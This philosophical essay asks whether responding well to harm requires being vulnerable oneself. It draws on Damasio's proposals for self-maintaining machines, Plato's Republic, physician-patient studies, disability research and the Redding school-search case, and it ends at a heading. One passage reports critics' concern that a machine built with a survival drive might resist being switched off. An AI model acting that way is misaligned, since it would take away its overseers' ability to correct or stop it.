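# Understanding harm without being able to suffer it

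## The claim that only the vulnerable can respond well to harm

Some philosophers and scientists hold that only a being that can itself be harmed can respond skillfully to harm in others. This vulnerability-based account starts from the ordinary observation that people seem to draw on their own injuries, losses and fears when they respond to those of others. A mother who has lost a child, for example, knows something about another bereaved mother that is not in a textbook on grief. The account has consequences for people born unable to feel pain and for the God of classical theology, who cannot suffer, but most of its recent defenders are thinking about machines, which engineers would like to use to care for the old and the sick.

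The best-known reply is that first-hand experience cannot be necessary, because good physicians treat cancers they have never had and good judges weigh injuries they have never suffered. Their understanding of these harms is second-hand, meaning that it comes from other people's words, behaviour or records.

### Having something to lose

Engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio object that this leaves out whose goals they are. A chess program wins games for the people who run it, and nothing happens to the program if it loses. Living things have their own goal of staying alive. They pursue it through homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as temperature, fluids and blood chemistry within the range they need to survive. In animals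 with minds, feelings such as hunger, cold and ease reflect how that regulation is going. Man and Damasio propose building machines that work the same way, with the help of soft robotics, which uses pliable materials. Such a machine would have self-preservation as its overarching goal and something equivalent to feelings for judging its own behaviour. They suggest that it might then care about what it does.

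Four years later, Man and Damasio joined a larger group that drew the moral conclusion. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) observed that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on cognitive empathy (correctly representing what another feels) and on performing the appropriate reply, while neglecting affective empathy (being affected oneself by what another feels). They argued that a machine with only cognitive empathy resembles a sociopath, who can read people well but is indifferent to what they feel. They proposed artificial vulnerability as the remedy.

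Put together from these papers and from Damasio's later remarks, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can write down in advance a rule for every way in which people get hurt, so a skilled responder has to act well where no rule applies.
2. In those situations a correct description of the other person's state is not enough. The harm has to matter to the responder.
3. Things matter only to a being with something of its own at stake, some condition that it must keep up and could fail to keep up.
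4. Only a vulnerable being has anything at stake in that sense.
5. A vulnerable being can come to care about others by registering harm to them as if it were harm to itself.
6. So an invulnerable being may name and predict the suffering of others, but it will not respond to that suffering with skill.

The opening premise is the easiest to accept. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California about this research, gives the example of a program that schedules operations and starts to favour patients whose insurance pays more. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist there and another author of the 2023 paper, points out that a model flexible enough to be useful in ways nobody anticipated can also do unexpected harm. If he is right, any list of prohibitions will eventually miss a case, and something like a motive will have to guide the model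 instead.

Crable argues that machines lack even the restraint of human sociopaths, who at least fear repercussions for themselves. But this comparison is also a problem for the account. Although sociopaths are as vulnerable as anyone else, they lack a connection between other people's harm and their own motives. Their case is therefore decent evidence that this connection matters, but no evidence that vulnerability does. It also explains why the argument needs its fifth premise, since vulnerability alone does not produce care. Crable quotes Damasio's formula that an empathic machine has to choose its actions as though whatever hurts or helps other people were also happening to the machine. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) report that simulated agents helped a partner only when the partner's distress affected their own state.

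A defender can answer that if nothing is ever good or bad for the machine, there is nothing in it for another's distress to connect to. This is a fair answer, and it depends almost entirely on the premise that things matter only to a being with a stake of its own.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), another paper co-written by Damasio, is the fullest attempt to explain how a stake in one's own survival could grow into concern for others. Its terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions serve it. A terminal state, modelled on death, is one from which the agent can reach no other state. An agent's integrity is its ability to avoid terminal states, and its health is the probability that it will keep avoiding them over a given period. Its vulnerability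 is the extent to which changes in its own parts (its sensors, its limbs, the policy by which it picks actions) raise the chance of ending up in a terminal state. For example, a camera that fogs in the rain makes a robot vulnerable if the robot is likely to drive off a ledge when it can't see.

The argument then turns to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state, because every action leads to the same outcome. An agent that wants to last will therefore try to keep its empowerment high over the long run. Other agents can lower its empowerment by blocking its options, or raise it by pooling resources and information with it to open up futures that neither could reach alone. The more ambitious claim is that the line between a physical agent and its surroundings depends partly on what it can predict and coordinate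 with, because the agent is part of the world it acts on and controls even its own body imperfectly. A reliable partner may fall inside that line, and the agent then looks after the partner's options as it looks after its own.

This is a plausible account of why allies protect each other, but it has an obvious gap as an account of care. The paper describes helping others as "instrumentally valuable" and only potentially more than that, yet the people who most need care are often of no use to their carers. A hospice patient with a week to live will not widen anybody's range of futures. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that once the self has expanded to include partners, it will stay that way. That may be true of humans, but nothing in the definitions guarantees it.

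The argument would also be empty if programmers built in the moral judgments that vulnerability is supposed to explain. In Crable's description of how artificial vulnerability might work, programmers label certain internal variables as the machine's "health" and arrange for bad actions to upset them and good actions to steady them. The programmers have then already decided which actions are good, and the "health" variable works like any other reward signal. For vulnerability to explain moral skill, the machine's sense of what hurts others has to come from its own exposure to harm.

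Critics also worry about giving machines a drive to survive. *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, made this point early. AI's lack of a survival instinct had been a reason not to fear it, and two neuroscientists, Man and Damasio, were proposing to give it one. Their reply was to add empathy, through two rules for robots: feel good and feel empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off, but they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous. This dispute is about whether to build such machines, and the account could be true even if building them is a bad idea.

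### The physician and the judge

The reply based on the physician and the judge goes back to the third book of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC (408d to 409e in the standard numbering). Socrates and a young man named Glaucon are discussing what kinds of doctors and judges a well-run city needs. Glaucon proposes that the best doctors will have handled the most bodies, healthy and sick, and that the best judges, likewise, will have mixed with all sorts of people. Socrates tells him that he has put two unlike cases into one question.

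In the *Republic*, Socrates says that doctors do best if they study medicine from childhood, see as many very sick bodies as they can, and have had all the diseases themselves. He considers robust health a disadvantage for them. A judge, by contrast, should have had no part in wrongdoing when young, and should come to know injustice late, through long study of it as "an alien thing in alien souls". In Benjamin Jowett's translation, "knowledge should be his guide, not personal experience."

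He explains the difference by what each of them works with. A doctor treats the patient's body with his mind, not with his own body, and a mind can stay sound through any number of fevers, so illness teaches him without damaging the mind he works with. A judge governs souls with his soul, and if he learned about crime by committing crimes, he would damage the soul he judges with.

Socrates admits that good people are easy to fool when young, because they have no pattern of wickedness in themselves to compare others with. But he thinks the experienced wrongdoer is at a greater disadvantage. Such a man looks shrewd among other wrongdoers, since he judges everyone by the patterns in himself. Among decent people he becomes stupid, because he distrusts them at the wrong moments and has no pattern of a sound character by which to recognise theirs. Socrates concludes that a naturally virtuous person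 can in time come to know both virtue and vice, but a wicked person never can.

The physician in this passage is a poor example to cite against the vulnerability-based account, because Socrates thinks a doctor is better for having been ill, which is close to what defenders of the account believe. Plato's judge lacks experience of *doing* wrong, but Socrates doesn't rule out his having suffered it, for instance by being robbed, slandered or beaten. The passage supports the idea that a person can learn to recognise a condition of soul by long observation without ever having been in it. Socrates doesn't address whether someone who had never suffered injustice could tell how much it hurts.

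*Doctors and Judges*, Douglas Drabkin's teaching commentary on the passage for LibreTexts, raises an objection. Patients in drug treatment programmes need to trust that their counsellors know what they are going through, and offenders may need the same from those who deal with them, so perhaps the best judges are reformed criminals. This is a good objection, but it concerns trust as much as knowledge. A counsellor who has never been addicted could understand addiction perfectly and still fail because the patient does not believe that they understand.

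Leaving Socrates aside, the modern form of the reply has a gap of its own. The physician who has never had cancer has had toothache, influenza, bad nights and bad news. She knows that she will die. The judge who has never been in prison has at some time been powerless, if only as a child. Writers in care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another, insist on how general this is. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) treats vulnerability as a condition of persons as such, which comes with having a body and needing others, and *Why care resists coding*, an article on medical AI, takes over the view that all of us are perpetually vulnerable in different ways. (Care ethicists mostly use the point to explain why people who can be hurt have a claim on our help. That the helper must be hurtable too is a further claim.)

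So the reply proves that no *particular* harm is necessary for responding well to it. It doesn't prove that the physician could respond well without any harm at all. She manages without cancer and would manage without the toothache, but it doesn't follow that she could manage without every harm, just as a person can go without any given meal but not without all of them.

The facts about doctors also do not show that responding well to harm requires vulnerability. Every good doctor has been vulnerable, but so has every bad one. When everyone has a feature, finding it in skilled people is no evidence that the skill depends on it. To make progress, one has to find or imagine beings who lack more of the features that all doctors share.

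### What exactly is missing

Discussions of this subject tend to run together three conditions, which differ a good deal in how much they take away.

Someone who has never suffered a particular harm may still have suffered similar ones. A cardiologist with a healthy heart has never had a heart attack, but she has been out of breath on a staircase and frightened in the night. When a patient describes a heart attack, she can start from those experiences and adjust for the differences.

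A person may lack a whole kind of feeling. The clearest example is people born unable to feel pain, who have no milder pain from which to imagine a worse one. Others lack certain emotions. Nerantzi, writing on the comparison of AI systems with psychopaths, quotes Jack Abbott, an American convict who published a book in 1981 and said he knew certain emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". He could imagine having them, and so in a sense knew what they were, but he did not have them. Nerantzi reads this as emotional and moral language without genuine moral understanding. Abbott could still be hurt in many other ways, and so can people who feel no pain, who may be injured more easily than most.

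Or a being may, unlike any human, be unable to suffer harm at all, whether through injury, loss, frustration or death.

The physician and the judge are evidence about people who have never suffered the particular harm in question, whereas the vulnerability-based account, taken strictly, is about beings that cannot suffer any harm. Related views fall at different points between the two. The philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that moral agency requires some experience of pain. Aristotle thought that we pity others for evils we expect might befall us, which depends more on what could still happen to a person than on what already has.

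It also matters whether "vulnerable" means harmable or sentient. A thing is harmable if events can make it worse off, for instance through injury, loss or death. It is sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad. An oak in a drought is harmable but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio says that plants and bacteria regulate themselves but lack feeling because they have no nervous system. A mind whose contentment no event could dim or end would be sentient but not harmable, though probably no such mind exists in nature. Any creature that can feel bad is harmable, because feeling bad makes it worse off.

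Defenders of the account slide between the two senses. When the interviewer in Nautilus suggests that a robot with a body would be vulnerable, Damasio agrees that one could take an axe to it, but adds that "we have a different kind of vulnerability", one that runs from birth through growth to decline and death. An axe can ruin a piano too, but nobody thinks this is bad *for the piano*. A machine that regulated itself in order to keep going would be less like a piano and more like an oak. But an oak cares about nothing, even though it has a life to lose, so harmability alone cannot be what makes things matter, and the account also needs feeling. *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (Cooperman, 2026) reports that Damasio's recent book denies both to present systems, because a language model has no body and so no such feelings, and no life and so nothing to lose.

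The link between vulnerability and feeling in future machines is a hypothesis. Christov-Moore and colleagues adopt the theory that feeling good begins with an improvement in an agent's forecast of its own integrity, and feeling bad with a decline. If the theory is correct, a self-maintaining robot with a good enough model of its own future has the beginnings of an inner life. Otherwise, the robot could maintain itself without feeling anything, as an oak does. Other engineers start with feeling rather than vulnerability. *Artificial consciousness*, a 2023 review, describes a proposal by Asada to give a robot a simulated pain system that is also triggered by signs of pain in others. It is just as uncertain whether a robot with such a system would feel pain.

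### A nurse and a frightened patient

"Responding well to harm" is too coarse a phrase to test anybody against. A small example shows how much is in it.

Suppose a man is on a surgical ward at night, waiting for a bowel operation in the morning. He tells the nurse that he is fine, but he has asked her three times when the anaesthetist comes in, and his book has been open at the same page since supper. To respond well, the nurse first has to notice that something is wrong despite what he says. She then has to judge how bad it is, because she has other patients to look after. Most people who are nervous before an operation get over it by themselves, but a few are so frightened that they leave before dawn. She also has to be moved to act, since her shift ends in ten minutes and the chart requires nothing further. If she does sit down with him, she has to fit what she does to this particular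 man. Some patients want the survival figures and others want to talk about football. This man's brother died under anaesthetic, and he wants someone to tell him exactly who will be watching his breathing.

Responding well to harm involves four tasks: noticing the harm, judging how bad it is, being moved to act, and fitting the response to the person. A good nurse usually does all four, but people can do some without the others. A con artist quickly notices fear and chooses his words to suit it, but it only moves him to ask for money. A patient's brother-in-law may be moved to tears and still say the wrong thing.

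Psychologists' divisions of empathy only partly match the tasks. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, distinguish cognitive empathy, affective empathy and empathic concern, which is a motivation to support someone's wellbeing or relieve their suffering. Empathic concern is roughly the same as being moved to act, and cognitive empathy helps with the other three tasks. Affective empathy doesn't match any single task, but it can help with several. If the nurse's own stomach tightens as the man talks, the feeling may tell her that something is wrong, give her a rough measure of it and make it harder for her to leave. Few would deny that affective empathy can do these things. People disagree about whether anything else can, and the answer may differ for each task. Those who compare machines with sociopaths have already conceded that much of the noticing can be done without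 affective empathy, since a sociopath who could not read people would be far less dangerous.

Having been through a harm oneself can make it harder to fit the response to the person now facing it. Suppose the nurse had the same operation two years ago and got through the night before by joking with the porters. She may well try jokes with the man. *Why care resists coding* lists projection and misrecognition among the known risks of empathy, and Socrates' shrewd criminal made a similar mistake when he judged every stranger by the patterns in himself. A colleague who has never had surgery has no such experience to go by, and might be quicker to ask the man what is worrying him.

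## Physicians and the illnesses and disabilities they have not had

In the *Republic*, Socrates wants doctors to have had every disease themselves. No medical school could require that, but some doctors do become ill, and researchers have asked them what they learned from it.

### Doctors who became patients

Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, was depressed for three months and stopped eating, sleeping and generally functioning. Listening to depressed people is part of a psychiatrist's job, yet he says in *Trading places when doctors become patients*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, that he "had not appreciated" what his patients went through when they were grieving or depressed.

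Klitzman also interviewed other doctors with serious illnesses. For *“Patient-time”, “doctor-time”, and “institution-time”* (2007) he talked to 50 of them, twice each and for two hours at a time, about being ill and about conflicts over time in healthcare. (Four days is quick for a biopsy result by a laboratory's standards, and very slow by the standards of the person waiting for it.)

Other doctors tell similar stories. *When physicians become patients* (2025), by van Helvoort, van Dijsseldonk and Post, describes a podcast series on the subject. One doctor, the head of an emergency department, felt violently sick 500 metres into the cycle ride to work and became a patient of the department's own team. This doctor now teaches trainees that what is obvious to them may not be obvious to the patient. In *'Reluctant pioneer'*, an interview study of doctors with long COVID, a doctor called Kate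 recalls being irritated by patients who weren't pleased when a test came back normal. Doctors see a normal result as good news, but for a patient who still feels ill it can mean that nobody knows why.

These lessons are surprisingly easy to state: waiting is hard, the obvious needs explaining, and a normal result won't cheer up someone who is still ill. Patients could have told the doctors all of this, and no doubt many tried. Kate said she "hadn't thought about it", which suggests that the problem was inattention more than a lack of information. Becoming ill is a very effective way for doctors to start paying attention to these things, but it may not be the only way. In *Using patient storytelling to improve medical students’ empathy in Japan*, a man who had had kidney disease since primary school told students at the University of Tokyo how remarks by doctors and nurses had marked turning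 points in his life. One of his messages, about as easy to state as Kate's discovery, was that blaming patients can make them sicker.

Klitzman's remark about depression is harder to explain this way. A psychiatrist knows the symptoms and has heard patients describe them at length. He seems instead to have missed how bad depression is, and philosophers disagree about whether words can teach that.

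The interviews are weak evidence that illness makes better doctors. The doctors are describing their own improvement, and their patients may not have noticed any. Kate says only that she hopes to become more empathetic. Doctors who found their illness instructive are also probably more eager to talk about it than doctors who just found it unpleasant.

### Kinder or harsher

Psychologists have tested more generally whether people who have been through a hardship respond better to others facing the same one. Their subjects were students and members of the public rather than doctors, and the results seem to conflict.

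*Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) reports a study of 54 people who took part in a polar plunge, an event at which people enter icy water. They read a story about a man called Pat, who joins a plunge team but leaves before his turn because he can't stand the cold. The researchers randomly assigned some to read the story before their own plunge and others to read it in the week after. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat and more contempt.

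The researchers found the same pattern with other hardships. In one study, students judged an employee who had been too exhausted to finish a test that involved memorising nine-digit numbers. Some students had just spent 20 minutes on the same test, some had taken it a week earlier, and some had never taken it. In another study, Americans who were currently, formerly or never unemployed read about an unemployed man who gives up looking for work and starts selling drugs. People who had or hadn't been bullied read about a bullied boy who either carries on or loses control and injures other students. The numbers below are average compassion on a scale from 1 to 7, except for the memory test, where the students rated the employee's competence out of 100.

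| Hardship (participants) | Person judged | Judge had been through it | Judge never had | Judge in the middle of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar plunge (54) | Man who backs out | 3.54 | 4.60 | – |
| Memory test (135) | Employee who can't finish | 41.9 | 47.4 | 54.3 |
| Unemployment (227) | Man who turns to selling drugs | 4.36 | 4.78 | 5.15 |
| Bullying (323 across all versions) | Boy who lashes out | 4.89 | 5.43 | – |
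| Bullying | Boy who carries on | 5.98 | 5.68 | – |

Ruttan and colleagues attribute this to how people remember distress. Someone who has got over a divorce remembers that it was awful but can't bring back the feeling, so she underestimates how distressing it is. She also knows that she got through it. Together these make the divorce seem easier than it was, and someone who struggles to cope with one seems weak. In the unemployment study, people who had once been out of work rated unemployment as less difficult to overcome than people who never had (4.60 against 5.01 out of 7), and this statistically accounted for some of their harshness. Knowing more about unemployment doesn't by itself explain the harshness, because people who were still looking for a job knew about it too and were the most lenient of all.

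The differences are modest, around half a point out of seven in the unemployment and bullying studies. In the memory test and unemployment studies, the main statistical comparison also combined people who had never had the experience with people still going through it, and the second group differed more from the veterans. The evidence that veterans are harsher than *novices* therefore comes mostly from the plunge and bullying studies. Still, few people expect this harshness. When the researchers asked 112 people whether a teacher who had overcome bullying or one with no experience of it would punish the violent boy more mildly, 99 chose the teacher who had overcome it. Livne‐Tarandach, Jazaieri and Rabelo (2024) have since extended the finding to distress at work, in *Previously endured distress reduces the quality of the compassion extended toward sufferers*.

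In *Suffering and Compassion*, Lim and DeSteno (2016) asked 224 Americans about the injuries, violence, bereavements and disasters in their lives, and about how readily they felt compassion. People who had been through more severe adversity reported more compassion, as those 99 people would have predicted. The standardised coefficient was 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among 51 students, it was 0.51.

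Those students had also watched a staged scene. A man working for the experimenters drew 45 minutes of tedious tasks, said he felt unwell and had a doctor's appointment, asked to reschedule, and finally agreed to stay. The students could leave or take over some of his work, and 16 of the 51 helped. Students whose compassion was one standard deviation above average worked about four minutes longer than students one standard deviation below. In the online study, the same difference in compassion corresponded to an extra 25 cents donated to the Red Cross, out of a possible dollar.

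The differences in minutes and cents are between more and less compassionate people, which isn't quite the same as between people who have and haven't suffered. Lim and DeSteno also point out that they couldn't randomly assign people to hard lives, so something else may explain the link. They report in a footnote that the severity of the students' past adversity was unrelated to how well they recognised emotions in a separate test. Of the four tasks in responding to harm, then, past suffering was associated with being moved to act, but not clearly with noticing.

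The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. The man in the laboratory asks to leave but stays and carries on, so he is more like the bullied boy who carries on than the one who lashes out. People who had been bullied felt slightly more compassion than others for the boy who carried on, though this could be due to chance. Lim and DeSteno never asked anyone to judge a person who had given up. They also added up adversity of every kind, whereas the harshness in the other experiments was specific to a hardship people had been through themselves. When the boy lashed out because a sibling had died, having been bullied made no difference to how people judged him.

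Timing may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In Lim and DeSteno's online study, Americans whose troubles were more recent showed slightly less concern for others. However, *Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs* (Lim, 2024) cites research in which people with recent troubles did more to help others from day to day.

If this carries over to medicine, a cardiologist who has recovered from a heart attack will be sympathetic to a patient who is doing his exercises but may be unsympathetic to one who has gone back to smoking, even though the smoker probably needs her sympathy more.

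### What doctors believe about disabled lives

Doctors also have to judge how bad their patients' conditions are, and they have never had most of them. Disability is a good test of these judgments because researchers can ask disabled people much the same questions they ask doctors.

*Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 practising US doctors in seven specialties. Of these doctors, 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a little or a lot worse quality of life than other people. Only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients equally good care, and 56.5% strongly agreed that they welcomed such patients into their practices. The researchers remark that it is hard to imagine doctors admitting to similar views of an ethnic minority.

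Personal experience of disability made no visible difference to the doctors' answers. Over a third of them had a significant disability or a disabled relative. Of these, 84.0% thought that disabled people have a worse quality of life, compared with 81.7% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that personal experience corrects a doctor's estimate, because the question didn't separate disabled doctors from doctors with disabled relatives, and just 25 respondents needed an accommodation to do their jobs. Disabled doctors are rare in general. In *Workplace Accommodations and Attrition Among Physicians With Disabilities* (2026), 154 of 5,917 doctors (2.6%) reported a disability.

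Doctors' wrong beliefs about disability can harm patients. Iezzoni and colleagues describe doctors who assumed that no patient with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury, and so refused to numb the skin before a biopsy of the lower leg. Some of these patients were in excruciating pain. Other doctors have skipped cervical screening for disabled women, assuming they weren't sexually active, or have assumed that a disabled woman with early breast cancer won't mind losing the breast. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American states drew up rules for rationing ventilators that explicitly excluded disabled people, and in March 2020 the federal Office for Civil Rights warned against denying care because of quality-of-life judgments.

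*Attitudes of healthcare professionals towards persons with disabilities*, a 2026 review, includes a less bleak survey, in which 71.7% of healthcare providers had a positive attitude overall. Attitude was not significantly related to special training or to working with disabled people in that study. A doctor can be warm towards disabled patients and still think their lives are worse than they are, and pity may even encourage this mistake.

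### The same condition from inside and outside

Disabled people often rate their lives more highly than outsiders do. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) reports interviews with 153 disabled people, in which 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. The paradox is the contrast with outside observers, most of whom see such lives as undesirable.

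This figure doesn't refute the doctors' beliefs, though people often cite it as if it did. The doctors compared disabled people with everyone else, while the interviewees rated their own lives, and a life can be good and still be somewhat worse than average. Nearly half of the interviewees also did not call their lives good. To find out whether outsiders overestimate a harm, researchers have to ask both outsiders and the people who live with it to rate the same thing on the same scale.

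Health economists use a method called the time trade-off to measure how people value life with a condition. An interviewer describes the condition and offers a choice between ten years with it and a shorter time in perfect health, then varies the shorter time until the participant finds the two equally good. If ten years with the condition are worth nine healthy years to someone, the condition has a utility of 0.9 for that person, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1.

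In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, Carlisle, Kowalski and colleagues (2025) used this method with 70 members of the public and 72 people who had had thyroid cancer. Everyone rated ten descriptions of life with a small thyroid tumour, ranging from regular monitoring without surgery to permanent nerve damage. The public gave all ten a lower utility than the survivors did. The average gap, after adjustment for age, sex and income, was 0.044, which over ten years equals about 5.3 months of healthy life. So if a member of the public thinks ten years with the cancer are worth nine healthy years, a similar survivor would value them at about nine years and five months.

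Five months in ten years is a meaningful difference for a cancer this mild. Adding a complication such as nerve damage to the description lowered the ratings by 0.066, or about eight months, so having had the disease shifted people's ratings two-thirds as far. The five-month estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about one month to about ten. The researchers also stopped recruiting early, once the gap had reached statistical significance, which tends to exaggerate such gaps.

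The gap also doesn't appear everywhere. Carlisle and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 earlier time trade-off studies, in which patients and the public agreed about written descriptions and differed only when patients rated their own health. They also cite a study in which patients with bowel or breast cancer rated the same states of health lower than the public did. The gap seems to be reversed for pain. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) expected healthy people to underestimate conditions with no clear outward sign, and in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* they reported that patients in pain rated pain as worse than other people did. A doctor therefore can't correct her estimates by assuming that every condition is a bit less bad than it looks.

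Health systems use these ratings to compare treatments, so it matters whose ratings they use. Suppose the public gives a condition a utility of 0.8 and patients give it 0.9. By the public's rating, preventing the condition for ten years gains the equivalent of two healthy years, and keeping a person with the condition alive for ten years gains eight. By the patients' rating, the gains are one and nine. Using the patients' rating therefore raises the value of extending their lives and lowers the value of preventing the condition.

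### Whether patients have lowered their expectations

This assumes that the patients are right. A sceptic may reply that they have lowered their expectations. Philosophers call a desire that shrinks to fit what a person can get an adaptive preference, and the standard example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In a more serious case, a girl whose family has taught her that school is not for girls may say that she doesn't want to go, but most people would still think she is missing something. If disabled people's satisfaction is like hers, the doctors may be right.

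The sociologist Tom Shakespeare, quoted in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), distinguishes several processes that this objection conflates. People adapt by finding another way to do something, so a paralysed man still gets where he is going, but by wheelchair instead of on foot. They cope by revising what they expect, so someone who once wanted a ten-mile ramble becomes content with half a mile. They also come to value other things. Of these, only coping looks much like lowered expectations.

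The sceptic might also be saying that "good" has come to mean something less to a disabled person than to a doctor. The time trade-off avoids much of this problem because people answer in years rather than adjectives. Another solution is to ask people about the present moment instead of life as a whole. Riis, Ubel and colleagues (2005) did this with dialysis patients and healthy people, who recorded their moods many times over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, although the healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much unhappier.

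Better evidence for the sceptic comes from people who have recovered. They have lived both with the condition and without it, which is why *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* relies on their judgments. In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 195 people who had undergone a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties into a bag on the abdomen. Surgeons had since reversed it for 100 of them. These former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as 567 members of the public did.

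Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients worked out how bad life with a colostomy must have been from the same general theory that healthy people have, rather than really remembering it. If so, a doctor who recovered from an illness years ago might judge how bad it is little more accurately than a doctor who never had it. The former patients' error was also the opposite of the one in the unemployment study, where people who had come through a bad time thought it easier than others did. It seems that people can later overestimate or underestimate how bad their own experience was, and they have no obvious way to tell which they are doing.

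But the former patients may have remembered accurately. Carnegie Mellon University's *Optimism* describes a study, by some of the same researchers, that followed colostomy patients for six months and found that people adapt less well when they expect the condition to be temporary. Patients who were waiting for a reversal may have had a worse time than those who knew their colostomy was permanent. In that case, each group is reporting its experience correctly, and asking cured patients won't show how bad a permanent colostomy is.

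The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), objects to the sceptic's way of arguing. She thinks physical disability is a way of being different from most people, not in itself a way of being worse off, though she accepts that it can make life harder in some ways and that an unwelcoming society adds to the difficulty. People get used to all kinds of circumstances, and others call their contentment sour grapes only if they already think the circumstances are bad. There are independent grounds for thinking so in the case of the girl kept from school, but much of the relevant evidence about disability is what disabled people say about their lives, which the sceptic wants to discount. So the sceptic has to assume that disability is bad in order to dismiss the people who say otherwise. Barnes connects this with testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's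 word too little credit because of prejudice.

This seems right as a reply to wholesale dismissal, but it doesn't show that every report of contentment is accurate, because the girl who doesn't want to go to school could also be disabled. Taking disabled people at their word also means believing those who say their lives are bad, and people in chronic pain who rate their pain as worse than their doctors might guess.

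### Why outsiders get it wrong

Outsiders who overestimate a harm probably do so partly because of what they imagine. A healthy person asked about life in a wheelchair tends to picture having just lost the use of his legs, rather than an ordinary day years later when he is mainly concerned with other things. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2005), in *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations*, discuss the explanation that healthy people dwell on the onset of a condition and overlook how far people adjust to it emotionally. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, note that in numerous studies people also underestimated their own ability to adapt to bad circumstances.

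People may also rate health from different starting points. *It must be awful for them* applies prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, to ratings of health. In that theory, a change matters more the closer it is to a person's current state. A healthy person sees deafness as a big step down from full health. A deaf person starts from deafness and may care more about whether her hearing aid works. On this view, the two can disagree without either being wrong about the facts.

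Second-hand knowledge can fix all of this without much difficulty. A doctor can learn from a book that most people adjust, and can ask a patient what her days are like. According to Iezzoni and colleagues, disabled patients are frustrated by how little insight their doctors have into their daily lives. But a doctor who asks also has to believe the answers. If she assumes that every cheerful answer hides distress, more cheerful answers won't change her mind.

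Greenberg's *Can We Let Doctors Be Human?* quotes a doctor who suggests that doctors keep their distance from patients out of fear, because they are "scared down to our bones". In her view, if doctors saw patients as living the same lives they do, nothing would separate the two, and doctors "could easily become them." This is one doctor's guess about her profession, and surveys like the ones above don't test it. But it is easy to believe of someone who sees strokes and amputations every week and knows that either could happen to her.

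According to the vulnerability-based account, a doctor's exposure to harm helps her judgment. If the guess about fear is right, the same exposure can also distort it. A doctor who has struggled for breath has some idea of what it is like to depend on a ventilator. But if the idea terrifies her, she may decide too quickly that nobody would want to live that way, without asking the patient who does.

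## Judges and the strip search of Savana Redding

Judges, like doctors, work mostly on harms that happened to other people, but judges have to publish their reasons, which makes it easier to see where their understanding came from. In 2009 the US Supreme Court, made up of eight men and one woman, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, had to rule on whether officials at an Arizona school broke the law when they strip-searched a 13-year-old girl. While the case was pending, Ginsburg told a newspaper that some of the men didn't quite understand it.

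### The search

One morning in October 2003, Kerry Wilson, the assistant principal of Safford Middle School, took Savana Redding out of her maths class. He had caught another pupil, Marissa Glines, with painkillers, and she had told him they came from Savana. Most were prescription-strength ibuprofen, each equal to two ordinary Advil. The school didn't allow any medicine without permission. Savana denied knowing anything about the pills and let Wilson search her backpack, where he found nothing.

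Wilson then sent her to the nurse's office with his assistant and the school nurse, both women. They had her undress to her underwear, then pull it away from her body and shake it. They found no pills, and had found none when they searched Marissa the same way. Kim Wardlaw, a federal appeals judge, later ruled on the case. Drawing on Savana's sworn statement, Wardlaw (2008) wrote in *Redding v. Safford Unified Sch. Dist. # 1* that Savana hid her face so the women wouldn't see she was about to cry, and that Savana called the search the most humiliating experience of her life. Afterwards Wilson kept her on a chair outside his office for over two hours and didn't phone her mother.

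Savana's mother, April Redding, sued. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, a 1985 case about a schoolgirl's purse, the Supreme Court had ruled that a school search must not be "excessively intrusive" given the pupil's age and sex and what the school suspects. Judges must therefore gauge how bad a search is for the pupil. The courts also had to consider qualified immunity, a rule that protects officials from being sued personally unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

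| Court | Was the search unconstitutional? | Could the family sue the officials personally? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trial court | No | – |
| Appeals court, three judges (2007) | No, 2–1 | – |
| Appeals court, eleven judges (2008) | Yes, 8–3 | Only Wilson, 6–5 |
| Supreme Court (2009) | Yes, 8–1 | No, 7–2 |

### Changing for gym

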